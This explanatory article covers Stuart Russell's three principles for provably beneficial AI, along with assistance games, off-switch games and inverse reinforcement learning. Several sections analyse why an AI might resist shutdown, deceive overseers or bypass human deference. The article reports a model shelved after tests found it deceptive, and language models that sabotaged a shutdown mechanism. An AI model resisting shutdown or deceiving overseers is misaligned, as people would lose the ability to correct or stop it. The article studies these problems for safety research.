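# Stuart Russell's three principles for provably beneficial AI

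## Why does Russell reject fixed objectives, and what does he propose instead?

Stuart Russell's three principles are a proposal for designing artificial intelligence (AI) so that it keeps serving people however capable it becomes. Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, published them in *Human Compatible* (2019). A machine that follows them has a single aim, to satisfy human preferences. It starts out unsure what those preferences are and learns about them from what people do.

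Russell criticizes fixed objectives from inside the field. He and Peter Norvig wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a textbook used by over 1,300 universities, according to the publisher of the reissued *Human Compatible* (2023). In the slides for a 2019 version of his talk *Provably Beneficial AI*, Russell noted that the first three editions assume the machine is given its objective. In the fourth, the objective is hidden and the machine has to infer it.

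### The standard model

An *agent* is anything that perceives and acts, such as a person, a robot or a thermostat. Its *objective* is the result it works towards. For a driverless taxi, that might be getting a passenger to the airport terminal before their flight closes. *Utility* is a number for how desirable an outcome is. Suppose an engineer gives 100 to arriving on time and 0 to arriving late, and subtracts 5 for paying a toll. The motorway has a toll and gets the passenger there on time with probability 0.98. The back roads are free, but the probability of arriving on time is 0.9. The *expected value* of a choice is the average utility of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. That is 0.98 × 100 − 5 = 93 for the motorway and 0.9 × 100 = 90 for the back roads, so the taxi takes the motorway. *Reward* is utility given in steps. For example, the taxi might lose a point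 for every minute and gain 100 at the terminal. In reinforcement learning, a program uses trial and error to find a way of driving with a high expected total reward.

Somebody chose those numbers in advance, and the taxi treats them as certain. Russell calls this way of building machines the *standard model*, and he finds it well beyond AI. Control theorists, who design the systems that steer jumbo jets and dose insulin, minimize a cost function. Statisticians minimize an expected loss, the average penalty for wrong predictions. Economists design policies to maximize the utility of individuals or the welfare of groups, and operations researchers maximize a sum of rewards over time. In each case, a person specifies the quantity in advance and then uses mathematics to optimize it.

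Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, traces the idea from Aristotle, who held that we deliberate about means, not ends, to the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. They showed that an agent whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions (for example, if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C) behaves as though it were maximizing expected utility. When AI emerged in the 1940s and 1950s, researchers adopted this view of rationality and defined a machine as intelligent to the extent that its actions can be expected to achieve *its* objectives.

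Russell thinks the field went wrong when it applied a human definition of intelligence to machines, calling them intelligent to the extent that their actions can be expected to achieve their objectives. He argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that the definition suits people because they have every right to pursue their own objectives. A machine has no such right, and its only objectives are the ones somebody managed to write into it.

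### The King Midas problem

King Midas asked that everything he touched should turn to gold. He got precisely that, and then his food, his drink and his family turned to gold too. Russell calls it the *King Midas problem* when people get exactly the objective they stated and find that it left out things they care about. The label is still current: Walsh and Osborne (2026), in *AI's 'King Midas' problem*, apply it to a badly thought-out prompt that someone feeds into an advanced AI system. (Whether language models, which take prompts, fit the standard model at all is a separate question.)

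Russell argues first that almost nobody can write down a complete objective for the real world. The rules of Go define winning, but a medical treatment recommendation affects patients, families, doctors, insurers, hospitals and taxpayers, and nobody knows all their preferences when the case begins. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) summarized the difficulty: a designer would have to list and correctly weight every goal, subgoal, exception and caveat, and may not even know what the right ones are. For example, a taxi objective that covers only time and tolls omits the safety of cyclists, the speed limit and the passenger's motion sickness.

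An omission like that does little harm when the machine has few options. A taxi that can only follow marked lanes at a modest speed can hardly endanger the cyclist to save time. If it can freely choose its speed and route, including pavements, the best-scoring plan will sacrifice whatever the objective omits whenever that saves time. The objective is the same, but the machine now picks from a larger set of plans. So progress in AI makes the standard model more dangerous. Russell writes on page 172 of the book that the model worked well enough when machines were stupid and had limited scope, because people who had put in the wrong objective could usually switch the machine off, fix the problem and try again.

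This step assumes that the omitted goal competes with the stated one. If careful driving were also the fastest, leaving care out of the objective would do no harm. But time, money and materials are limited, so the objective of a machine with a wide enough reach will usually conflict with something people care about.

In the January 2017 slides of *Provably Beneficial AI*, Russell argued that staying in existence and acquiring more resources improve a machine's odds of achieving any primary goal. Nobody programs in these goals, which are called *instrumental* because they help achieve others. A taxi that someone switches off halfway never reaches the terminal, so a plan that blocks the switch scores higher than one that leaves it alone. Deception can help in the same way. Russell writes that the best plan might include making people believe they gave the machine a reasonable objective, to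 gain time to achieve the real one. A machine needs neither malice nor consciousness to behave in these ways.

The claim that any objective gives a machine reason to avoid being switched off and to acquire resources is slightly too strong. The objective "switch yourself off" is an obvious exception, and a machine whose task ends within a minute has little use for a larger power supply. The argument is also about optimal plans, so it applies only when a machine can recognize that its off switch matters and can find a way around it.

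Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, saw Arthur Samuel's checkers program learn to play far better than Samuel did, which led him to write *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* in 1960. He warned that people who use a machine "with whose operation we cannot interfere effectively" had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really desire. A wrong purpose becomes a danger, rather than just a nuisance, when people can't correct the machine.

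A popular reply is that we can just switch the machine off. In his 2017 slides, Russell answers sarcastically that a superintelligent entity would never think of that. Others suggest leaving out "human" goals such as self-preservation, so that the machine has no urge to resist. Russell replies that death isn't bad in itself for a robot; it's just "hard to fetch the coffee after you're dead." Even without a fear of dying, a robot whose objective is to fetch coffee has a reason to resist if it correctly predicts that it can't do so without power. This seems decisive against the suggestion as it stands, because self-preservation follows from the objective and the prediction and doesn't have to be built in. It doesn't rule out adding something else that would cancel the incentive, which is what Russell's own proposal amounts to. Russell also rejects giving machines no explicit goals at all, answering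 that we need to steer straight, not remove the steering wheel.

The psychologist Steven Pinker objects that it is incoherent to imagine a machine clever enough to rewire brains yet dim enough to wreak havoc through elementary misunderstandings. He considers balancing conflicting goals and grasping what a speaker means in context to be part of intelligence. Russell replies on pages 168 and 169 that the goals a machine knows about don't cover everything people care about, and nothing in the standard model makes a machine take the rest into account. Pinker may well be right that a very capable machine would understand what people meant, but in the standard model only the stated objective governs how it acts. Russell does take something from the objection. Ignoring obvious human displeasure looks stupid to us because we care about other people's preferences and know that we don't know all of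 them, and he proposes to build both traits into machines.

### Do click-maximizing feeds bear him out?

Russell's main real-world example is the software that picks items for social media feeds. Its designers typically set it to maximize click-through, the probability that a user clicks on an item shown. Russell claims on page 8 that changing users' preferences to make them more predictable achieves this better than learning what they already like. People with extreme political views are easier to predict, so the program pushes people towards extremes. The consequences he lists include the resurgence of fascism and, potentially, the end of the European Union and NATO.

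The mechanism is coherent, but it works only if the program's objective includes future clicks. A program that scores each item by its chance of an immediate click gains nothing from changing a reader, because the benefit comes later. If a program counts future clicks, raising a reader's click rate from 5 percent to 8 percent yields 30 extra clicks over the next thousand items, which can outweigh a few clicks lost along the way. Russell's later essay on the problem of control does specify that these algorithms manipulate people in pursuit of a "long-term objective", but whether a particular system has such an objective would have to be checked for each one.

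The link between extremity and predictability is less certain. Russell allows that there may be articles that die-hard centrists reliably click on, though he finds it hard to imagine what they would be. Correlations can't settle the matter, because people with extreme views may seek out extreme material unprompted. An experiment could settle it by randomly assigning comparable users to different feeds, then measuring whether their views move and whether their clicks become easier to predict. The later essay cites no such experiment for the claim. It cites a *Wired* article that Russell wrote with Olaf Groth and Mark Nitzberg, and makes a much weaker claim than the book does, that the effect "may be contributing" to polarization and extremism. The feeds are a plausible example of a badly chosen objective, but it is conjecture that they explain fascism's return.

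The 2019 slides give the example of image-labelling software, whose designers typically assign the same penalty to every wrong label. Under that objective, labelling a photograph of a person as a gorilla is no worse than any other error, although nobody at the company believes that, and the company then spends millions repairing the public relations disaster. Russell would have the program start out uncertain about how bad each error is, label the pictures that are safe to label, answer "don't know" for others, and ask people for more guidance.

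### The three principles

Russell begins his proposal on page 11 by changing the definition of machine intelligence. He replaces "intelligent" with "beneficial" and "their objectives" with "our objectives", so that machines are judged by how well their actions are likely to achieve people's objectives. The three principles on page 173 develop this idea.

Russell's first principle is that "the machine's only objective is to maximize the realization of human preferences." These preferences cover everything you might care about, however far in the future. If you watched two films, each showing in full a life you might lead, you could prefer one or be indifferent. Your preferences are your ranking of all such lives. Russell describes the machine as purely altruistic because it places no intrinsic value on its own existence. It may still protect itself because it has work to do, or because its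 owner would be unhappy about paying for repairs. Designers still fix the objective in advance, but its content depends on the preferences of the people the machine serves.

Russell's second principle concerns human preferences: "The machine is initially uncertain about what those preferences are." He calls such a machine humble. A machine that is sure of its objective has no reason to ask whether a plan is acceptable, or to heed people shouting at it to stop. An uncertain machine can treat the shouting as evidence that it may have got something wrong. In Russell's analysis, this uncertainty also gives it a reason to let people switch it off.

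Russell argues in both later essays that uncertainty about the objective changes a machine's behavior only if the machine can still receive more evidence about that objective. Suppose the taxi gives even odds to two possibilities: its passenger would enjoy a fast ride (worth +10) or would be terrified by one (worth −20). A normal ride is worth 0. The expected value of a fast ride is 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 20 = −5, so a taxi that can learn nothing more drives normally, just as it would if it had a fixed objective that averaged the two possibilities. If the taxi can ask first, half the time the passenger says yes and it gains 10; otherwise it drives normally and gets 0, so the expected value rises to 5. Russell considers this flow of information from people to machines, while the machine is running, the main difference between his model and the standard one.

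The last principle is that "the ultimate source of information about human preferences is human behavior." This ties the word "preferences" to something observable. Russell thinks a preference that could never affect any choice, actual or hypothetical, would probably be meaningless. The principle also lets the machine become more useful over time, as it learns to predict which things, and eventually which lives, a person would choose. Choosing pineapple pizza over sausage is simple evidence of a preference. Choices between whole futures are harder to interpret, and people make mistakes, so the machine has to allow for the gap between what they do and what they want.

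A machine that is very uncertain about human preferences can still be useful. The 2019 slides illustrate this with the coffee example. In the standard model, "fetch some coffee" becomes the robot's whole objective. In the new model, the request is evidence that coffee is probably worth more to this person, other things equal, than the robot had supposed. The robot may know almost nothing about the value of the carpet, the cat or the neighbor's car, but it can usually avoid harm by leaving them as they are, because people have already arranged the world according to their preferences.

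### What the principles are not

Russell warns on page 172 that the three principles are a guide for researchers and developers, not laws for machines to follow. They describe the kind of problem that designers should build the machine to solve.

Many people misread Russell's proposal and ask whose values he plans to put into machines, and some ask what gives a well-off Western scientist the right to choose. He replies that putting values in is the mistake he wants to avoid, because getting them right is so difficult and getting them wrong could be catastrophic. Instead, the machine would keep a separate predictive model for each person, billions of them if necessary. He considers this feasible because Facebook already maintained more than two billion profiles when he wrote. The comparison shows that storage is feasible, but a profile that predicts clicks is far from a model of which life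 someone would prefer. Separate models also don't determine what to do when people's preferences conflict, so his reply only partly answers the worry about whose values count.

Russell also wants to keep trolley problems, the puzzles about whether to kill one person to save several, out of the discussion. He argues that they are dilemmas because both sides have good arguments, and that machines could get most of them wrong without causing a catastrophe, whereas whether the human race should survive is not a dilemma.

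Some people fear that a machine that learns from people will pick up their vices. Russell answers that criminologists study criminals without becoming criminals. His example is an official who demands bribes for building permits because his salary is too low to put his children through university. A machine that watches him should infer that he badly wants his children to have an education. It has no reason to take bribes itself, because it is predicting his preferences rather than copying his conduct.

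Some of these misreadings grew out of Russell's own earlier wording. In his January 2017 slides, the robot maximizes the realization of "human values", and human behavior is "the best source" of information about them. The 2019 slides change "values" to "preferences" and "the best source" to "the source". The book changes "robot" to "machine" and calls behavior "the ultimate source". On page 178, Russell explains why he dropped "values". In economics and AI, value means roughly the same as utility and applies to anything "from pizza to paradise". In ordinary speech, values are what people consult in moral dilemmas, and readers kept taking the word in that sense. He gives no comparable reason for "ultimate", which is a stronger claim than "best" because it implies that all other sources depend on behavior. This claim is easier to accept if behavior is defined broadly, as it is in the 2022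 essay, which counts commands, requests, permissions, inaction, artifacts and even social structures.

Russell has had similar trouble with "alignment", the usual word for making AI pursue what people want. *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (InternetUA, 2026), a Ukrainian account of an interview with him, reports that he first used the term in 2014 and now regrets it. He says people take it to mean that the only solution is a machine that matches us perfectly and knows exactly what we want, which he considers unattainable. He also rejects the idea of alignment as a one-time job after which the system can run by itself. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*. Russell commented,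 "I think it's about time," in The Information's account of the same interview, *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*, which reported that tests had shown the model to be deceptive and otherwise misaligned.

This is less of a retreat than the headline suggests, because the second principle already assumes that the machine does not know what people want. A machine that did know would have no need to keep learning from them. The scrapped model is weaker evidence for Russell's case than it looks. He predicted that a capable machine with a bad objective would be deceptive, but deceptive test results alone don't show that a bad objective was the cause. OpenAI could also still withhold the model, so it was not yet the machine Wiener had in mind, which nobody can interfere with. Russell would not let companies decide whether to release a model. In the same interview, he criticized a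 proposal by the leaders of Anthropic, a rival developer, to slow AI development, and called for compulsory government certification before a model reaches the market, as with passenger aircraft.

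## Why would an uncertain machine let itself be switched off, and when would it not?

The mathematics behind the three principles predates the book. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and a fourth author, defined a game in which a human and a machine share one payoff that only the human knows at the start. Many researchers now call this an *assistance game*.

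### The assistance game

At each step of the game, the human and the machine both see the world's current state, s, and choose actions aH and aM respectively. A transition rule, T(s′ | s, aH, aM), gives the probability that the world moves to state s′ next. Both players then receive the same reward, R(s, aH, aM; θ), where θ represents the human's preferences. The human knows the value of θ, while the machine has only a *prior*, which gives a probability to each value θ might have. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one. The best pair of strategies has the highest expected total of discounted rewards.

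The shared reward leads the human to teach and the machine to learn, although this definition doesn't explicitly require either. In an example from the paper, the human makes two office supplies (two paperclips, two staples or one of each), and the machine then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. If θ is 0.49, a human who ignored the machine would make two staples, because they are worth 1.02 and a mixed pair is worth 1. A machine that took this simply as a preference for staples would make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02, but a machine that infers she values the two about equally then makes 50 of each, worth 50.

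A human who acts without considering how the machine will interpret her may be unable to make her goal clear, even if she never errs. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) considers a case with two candidate goals, in which every action that is best under the true goal is also among the best under the other. Suppose the machine starts with even odds, and the human's action is the only best one under the true goal but one of two equally good ones under the other. The probability the machine assigns to the true goal then rises only to two-thirds. In the paper's remedy, much as with the mixed pair of office supplies, the human chooses an action with the machine's interpretation in mind, and the machine interprets it accordingly. Under certain conditions, one round of this is enough to recover an optimal solution of the whole game.

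A machine that can get no more evidence about θ behaves as if it had a fixed objective, like the taxi that couldn't ask its passenger about speed. In the office-supplies game, a machine that saw no demonstration and assigned equal probability to every θ from 0 to 1 would make 50 of each, as would a machine programmed with θ fixed at 0.5.

### The hotel booking

An off switch changes this, because a person reaching for it is evidence about θ. In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), the machine can act at once, bypassing the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the machine off.

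Russell gives a numerical example on pages 197 to 199 of *Human Compatible*. Robbie, a robot, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Harriet. It believes that the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to +60. Booking at once is therefore worth 10 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If Robbie waits for Harriet to decide, she will switch it off if the value is negative, which has a 40 percent chance and gives 0. Otherwise she will let it book, and the value will average 30. Waiting is therefore worth 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 30 = 18 on average, so Robbie waits.

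The result doesn't depend on these particular numbers. If U is the action's value to Harriet and she always decides correctly, she gets U when it is positive and 0 when it isn't, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)], where E means the expected value. Since max(U, 0) is never less than U or 0, its average can't be less than the average of U or less than 0, so E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0). The two sides are equal only if Robbie is sure that the action does no harm or sure that it does no good. Otherwise waiting is strictly better, even if Robbie is 99 percent confident that Harriet wants the hotel.

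The proof works only if Harriet's decision depends on what the booking is worth to her. If lightning might hit the switch instead, Robbie would learn nothing about the hotel by waiting to see whether it did. The expected value of waiting would be somewhere between that of acting and that of switching off, so Robbie could do at least as well by immediately choosing the better of the two.

### When asking is costly or Harriet makes mistakes

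Two extensions of the hotel example, which are not Russell's own arithmetic, show how much the result depends on Harriet answering accurately and with little inconvenience. Waiting is worth 18 and booking at once is worth 10, so asking is better only if interrupting Harriet reduces the value of waiting by less than 8. Suppose instead that the interruption doesn't inconvenience her, but she decides wrongly with probability e, whatever the stakes. She approves a good booking with probability 1 − e, which contributes 18(1 − e), and a bad one with probability e, which subtracts 8e. Waiting is then worth 18 − 26e, which falls below 10 when e exceeds 8/26, so Robbie stops deferring once Harriet is wrong more than about 31 percent of the time.

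That threshold shrinks quickly as Robbie grows more confident. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, changes the range to −10 to +90, so that Robbie is 90 percent sure Harriet wants the hotel. Booking at once is now worth 40 and waiting is worth 40.5, so an error rate of about 1.2 percent is enough to make Robbie book without asking. At any error rate above zero, a sufficiently confident Robbie would do the same. The errors can come from a bad microphone, or from people lying about their preferences, including to themselves.

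Neth's Robbie would still be willing to hear Harriet's answer, but it won't let her decide, because it would make the booking whatever she said. So a machine can value information from people without deferring to them. Neth also questions whether machines would always value the information. The theorem that free information never hurts on average assumes an agent that maximizes expected utility and is certain it will update its beliefs correctly. A machine that gives extra weight to worst cases may refuse evidence because the evidence could mislead it. This is a gap in the proof, but misleading answers from people seem the more serious problem because they are so common.

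Hadfield-Menell and his coauthors had already allowed for human error, in a milder form. Their example is a car driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler a big red off switch. In their model, the human mostly errs when little is at stake. She approves the action with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where e is now the mathematical constant and β measures how erratic she is. With β at 10, she would wrongly reject a booking worth 5 to her 38 percent of the time, and one worth 40 only 2 percent of the time. If Robbie's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², waiting beats the best alternative by

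σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C).

Here π′ is how steeply the chance of approval rises as the action gets better for her, and Pr(C) is the chance that she overrules Robbie's best guess. A machine therefore defers only if it is unsure and the person's decisions follow her interests. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*, dropped the bell-curve assumption and found that five statistics determine the machine's choice for any pattern of belief and irrationality.

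Making the machine as unsure as possible doesn't solve this problem. In the simulations in *The Off-Switch Game*, exaggerating the machine's uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, and it lost more usefulness when it had more actions to choose from.

Refusing to defer can also be good for the person. In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, including Russell, compared a machine that follows every order with one that uses orders as evidence of what the person wants. They proved that the best possible machine obeys every order only if the person is perfectly rational. With anyone else, it does better by sometimes disobeying, and as it learns, it ends up following only the orders that are best for them.

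If Robbie's beliefs about Harriet are accurate, it goes ahead without her only when her decision would leave her worse off on average, which is reassuring. Neth replies that the approach was meant to spare designers from writing down the right objective, and that writing down the right prior is presumably just as hard.

### What the machine knows and the human doesn't

Harriet's answers can also be poor because she lacks information. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, kept the human perfectly rational and the feedback free, but gave each player private knowledge. Russell is a coauthor here too. In their example, a person wants to delete some files. Her operating system is equally likely to be version 1.0 or 2.0, and only she knows which. The machine has code that is equally likely to suit only the old version or only the new one, and only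 the machine knows which. Running it has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the machine always waits, the person blocks the code on version 1.0, where it averages −1, and approves it on version 2.0, where it averages +2. The overall average is 1. The pair can do better if the machine runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. She can then infer that any code it asks about is modern, and she approves it only on version 2.0. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 5 + 0)/4 = 1.75. The best strategy therefore has the machine run the code without asking a perfectly rational human half the time.

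If the machine can tell the human everything it has observed, there is always an optimal strategy in which it defers to her. But partial measures can backfire. Garber and his coauthors constructed games in which allowing the machine one extra message takes it from always deferring to hardly ever deferring, and others in which giving the human better information makes the machine defer less. They leave open how often such cases arise in practice. A machine that can explain itself in ordinary language can convey far more than one extra message, but a very capable one could still know more than a person has time to take in.

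The human gains in these games when the machine doesn't wait. Garber and colleagues argue that this behavior may still be a concern, because the payoff in the model may not capture everything she cares about.

### False certainty

Russell (pp. 200–202) discusses what happens when the machine's model of a person is wrong. Suppose Robbie starts out certain that a paperclip is worth between 25¢ and 75¢ to Harriet, when it is really worth 12¢. Bayes' rule multiplies each value's prior probability by how well that value predicts the evidence, so a value that starts at zero probability stays there. Harriet's choices keep indicating a lower value, so Robbie converges on 25¢, the lowest it can consider. It becomes almost certain of this wrong value and has to explain any further protest from Harriet as a mistake.

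Leaving something out has the same effect. If the list of things people might care about omits the color of the sky, the machine acts as if it were certain that the color doesn't matter. It could then carry out a plan to fix the climate that turns the sky orange, and it would have no reason to ask first.

Russell's remedy is a prior broad enough to allow for preferences about things nobody thought to list, though he admitted that no working example existed when he wrote. Simulations by Milli and her coauthors support the general idea. A machine whose model left out features the person cared about disobeyed more than it should have, and sometimes did worse than one that blindly followed orders. When the model instead included irrelevant features, the machine was more obedient than it needed to be but eventually learned to do as well as possible. However, the machine could already observe and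 measure those irrelevant features, and leaving room for a feature it doesn't represent at all is harder.

The same researchers proposed a way for a machine to detect that its model is missing features. The machine obeys the first ten orders and checks, for each one, whether a model fitted to that order alone would have chosen the ordered action. If the model is sound, the two should nearly always match. If they often differ, the machine treats its model as inadequate and keeps obeying. In simulation, this helped when features were missing and did no harm otherwise.

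Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, argues that faults elsewhere in the program would defeat such a check. For example, a machine might be unable to distinguish a good action from a bad one and record both under the same name. It could then predict the person's orders perfectly, pass the check, and keep doing the bad action. If the good action is shutting down, the machine can ignore shutdown orders indefinitely.

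Carey's main example is a sign error. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ to the person and a safe one is worth 1, with θ equally likely to be 0 or 1. There is a 10 percent chance that a programmer has flipped the sign, so that the machine scores the risky action at 2 + 52θ. When θ is 1, the action is worth −50 to the person, but the faulty machine scores it at 54. The machine takes the action whatever anyone orders, even if it learns the true value of θ. The sign is flipped and θ is 1 in 5 percent of cases, which produces an average loss of 2.5, more than the person could ever gain from the game. Adding a shutdown instruction doesn't help, because the faulty machine ignores that too.

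The theorem in *The Off-Switch Game* is still correct, since it assumes that the machine has accurate beliefs about the person. Carey argues that people want an off switch mainly for cases where those beliefs are wrong.

### Fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, Harriet's decision is Robbie's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that another source might lead a machine to disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide. If Robbie could read Harriet's diary, for example, it could learn exactly what the hotel is worth to her and book only when that value is positive. This strategy is worth 18, the same as waiting, and Robbie would also still be running tomorrow.

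A machine that defers to people because it is uncertain has no reason to defer once it has learned all it can. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls this the *Problem of fully updated deference*. A machine that is unsure which of three utility functions is right may prefer shutdown to guessing, provided that people would then achieve a reasonably good outcome under whichever function is right. But it would do better to keep running, learn from people which function is right, and then pursue that one. If designers make the uncertainty impossible to resolve, the machine pursues an average of the three functions, which is itself a fixed objective. A machine that can foresee what it will eventually conclude also has a reason to resist shutdown now.

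This would be harmless if the machine ended up with the right utility function. Yudkowsky worries about a prior that leads to the wrong one even after the machine has seen all the evidence. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with a machine that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favorite color. The machine is uncertain about the color and wants to learn it from people, so it asks them, hears that it is red, and makes red paperclips.

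The same post argued that someone still has to write the rules for working out what people want, and that this only moves the problem up a level. In replies printed in the post, Russell answered that guessing the square root of a trillion-digit number is very different from writing an algorithm for square roots and proving it correct. Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning preferences is almost certainly much simpler than the preferences themselves, but replied that a wrong rule still gives the machine no reason to accept shutdown. Russell also maintained that a machine that starts from a weak prior and gradually converges would let people switch it off, for the reasons in the original paper.

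Who is right depends on the machine's prior. Russell is right if the prior gives some probability to people's real preferences and their behavior is informative enough, because the machine will then know what they want by the time it stops deferring. If the prior excludes those preferences, Yudkowsky is right that the off switch fails when people need it. Russell proposes a weak prior to avoid excluding them, but nobody in the exchange offers a way to check whether a given prior is weak enough.

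### Adding obedience separately

Carey instead proposes a small shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify rigorously, that works even if the rest of the program is faulty. In the sign-error game, a machine with a hard-coded response to the shutdown order is worth 0.9 to the person on average, because she can stop the faulty version before it does damage. The approach is weak when the machine can avoid situations in which it would receive the order. Rewarding it heavily for shutting down makes it shut down all the time. Compensating it for exactly what it expects to lose works only if avoiding the button leaves it worse off, and a machine that could reuse the button's parts would have a small incentive to remove the button. Carey thinks that a module the machine has no incentive to remove is feasible within an assistance game, but doesn't construct one.

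Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, combine both approaches. They recast the problem as a *signalling game*, in which one player has private information and sends a message to the other. Here the messages are the human's stated preferences, and the machine learns her utility from them with standard machine-learning models. They prove that the machine always stays under her supervision if she is fully rational. If she makes mistakes, it stays under her supervision only if it tracks its uncertainty about her utility, so a model that outputs a single best guess isn't enough. They also find that she has no incentive to lie. People can appear to make mistakes when they are forced to choose between two answers from a language model, which is common practice. Someone who can't rank the answers may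 choose differently each time and so look irrational, which weakens the machine's reason to defer. Letting people answer "I can't compare these" would avoid this problem.

The three authors give the shutdown order absolute priority instead of relying on the machine's uncertainty, so no amount of success at the task can outweigh disobeying it. Ordinary expected utility can't express this, because enough small gains always add up to more than one large loss. They were responding partly to an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, in which several language models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish their tasks.

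Absolute priority would protect people from an overconfident Robbie, but Robbie would also have to obey the toddler in the car as it would an adult. Benavoli and his coauthors also concede that the rule is hard to learn from preference data. Designers would probably have to write it in by hand, which would give the machine a small fixed objective when it was supposed to have none.

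## Can behavior show what people want, and whose preferences count?

Under the third principle, the machine learns about preferences from behavior, so it needs a way to infer what a person wants from what they do. The basic method is *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL), which Russell proposed in 1998. He and Andrew Ng published algorithms for it in 2000. IRL reverses reinforcement learning by starting with the behavior and inferring the reward.

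In the Bayesian version, the machine starts with a prior over possible rewards and updates it by Bayes' rule. Suppose Robbie gives even odds to two possibilities, that coffee is worth 2 more to Harriet than tea or that tea is worth 1 more than coffee. Robbie also assumes that she picks a drink with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is how much more that drink is worth to her than the other. A coffee lover would then pick coffee 88 percent of the time and a tea lover 27 percent. If Harriet picks coffee, the probability that she is a coffee lover rises from 50 to 77 percent, and if she picks it again, to 91 percent. The formula for her choices is the same model of human error as in the off-switch game, known as *Boltzmann rationality*. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the usual choice in machine learning.

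IRL assumes Harriet acts as if she were alone, but in the office-supplies game she may choose what to make in order to teach Robbie her preferences. Russell shows on pages 194 to 196 when teaching him benefits her. A paperclip is again worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ.

Suppose that when Harriet makes two of a kind, Robbie makes 90 more of that kind, and when she makes one of each, Robbie makes 50 of each. Making two staples then leads to a total value of 92(1 − θ), while making one of each leads to 1 + 50 = 51 whatever θ is. The two options are equal when θ is about 0.446. By symmetry, Harriet switches to two paperclips at about 0.554, and between those values she makes one of each. If θ is 0.45, she would make two staples if she were alone, because they are worth 1.10 and a mixed pair is worth 1.00. With Robbie watching, two staples lead to a total of 50.60 and a mixed pair to 51.00, so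 she makes the mixed pair, giving up 0.10 on her own items to teach Robbie.

Robbie can't do better by changing its response either. If every θ was equally likely at the start, two staples mean that θ is between 0 and 0.446. At the average of that range, 90 staples are worth about 70, while 50 of each are worth 50. After one of each, the average is 0.5, so 90 of either kind would be worth 45, less than the 50 from making 50 of each.

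An IRL program that assumed Harriet was working alone and making no mistakes would infer from the mixed pair that θ is exactly 0.5. The error does no harm here, since 50 of each is still the right answer. But if the program later had to choose between 100 staples and 100 paperclips, it would rate them equally, although at θ = 0.45 the staples are worth 55 to her and the paperclips 45.

The meaning of the mixed pair is a convention, and *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* lists such conventions among the things that emerge when people and machines adapt to each other. Harriet and Robbie could have settled on a different one. If she made two paperclips to signal for staples, and two staples to signal for paperclips, she would end up with 72.4 instead of 73.6 when θ is 0.2. The reversed code works nearly as well, so Robbie has to know which version she is using.

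Spoken orders need interpreting too. On pages 203 to 205, Harriet stops at a gas station in the desert and sends her robot, Robbie, for coffee, but the station has none. If Robbie took the order as its goal, it would travel to the nearest town, two hundred miles away, and return ten days later with the dried-up remains of a cup of coffee. Meanwhile, the station's owner would have kept Harriet supplied with iced tea and Coca-Cola.

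Russell wants Robbie to treat Harriet's order for coffee as evidence of what she believes as well as what she wants. He draws on the philosopher Paul Grice, who studied how listeners work out what speakers mean beyond their literal words. Harriet's order shows that she expects Robbie to find coffee nearby at a price she would pay, because otherwise she wouldn't have asked. If the nearest cup is two hundred miles away or costs $22, she was mistaken, and Robbie should probably go back and tell her. She may have only wanted something to perk her up, in which case tea would also work.

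### Telling mistakes from wishes

So far Harriet has been fairly good at getting what she wants, but chess players often aren't. Whoever loses a game made a move that led to the loss, and a machine that assumed perfect rationality might well conclude that the player wanted to lose. Russell uses this to argue that machines must take into account how people actually think. For instance, someone writing an essay decides to write the introduction, then works her way down to sentences and keystrokes, rather than comparing every possible sequence of words. To understand any given sentence or keystroke, a machine needs to know roughly where she is in that process.

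But a machine that has only people's behavior to learn from would have to infer both what they want and how they think from it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that this doesn't work without further assumptions. They describe a person as a reward and a *planner*, which turns the reward into behavior and includes the person's biases. Any reward can explain the observed behavior if the planner is chosen to fit.

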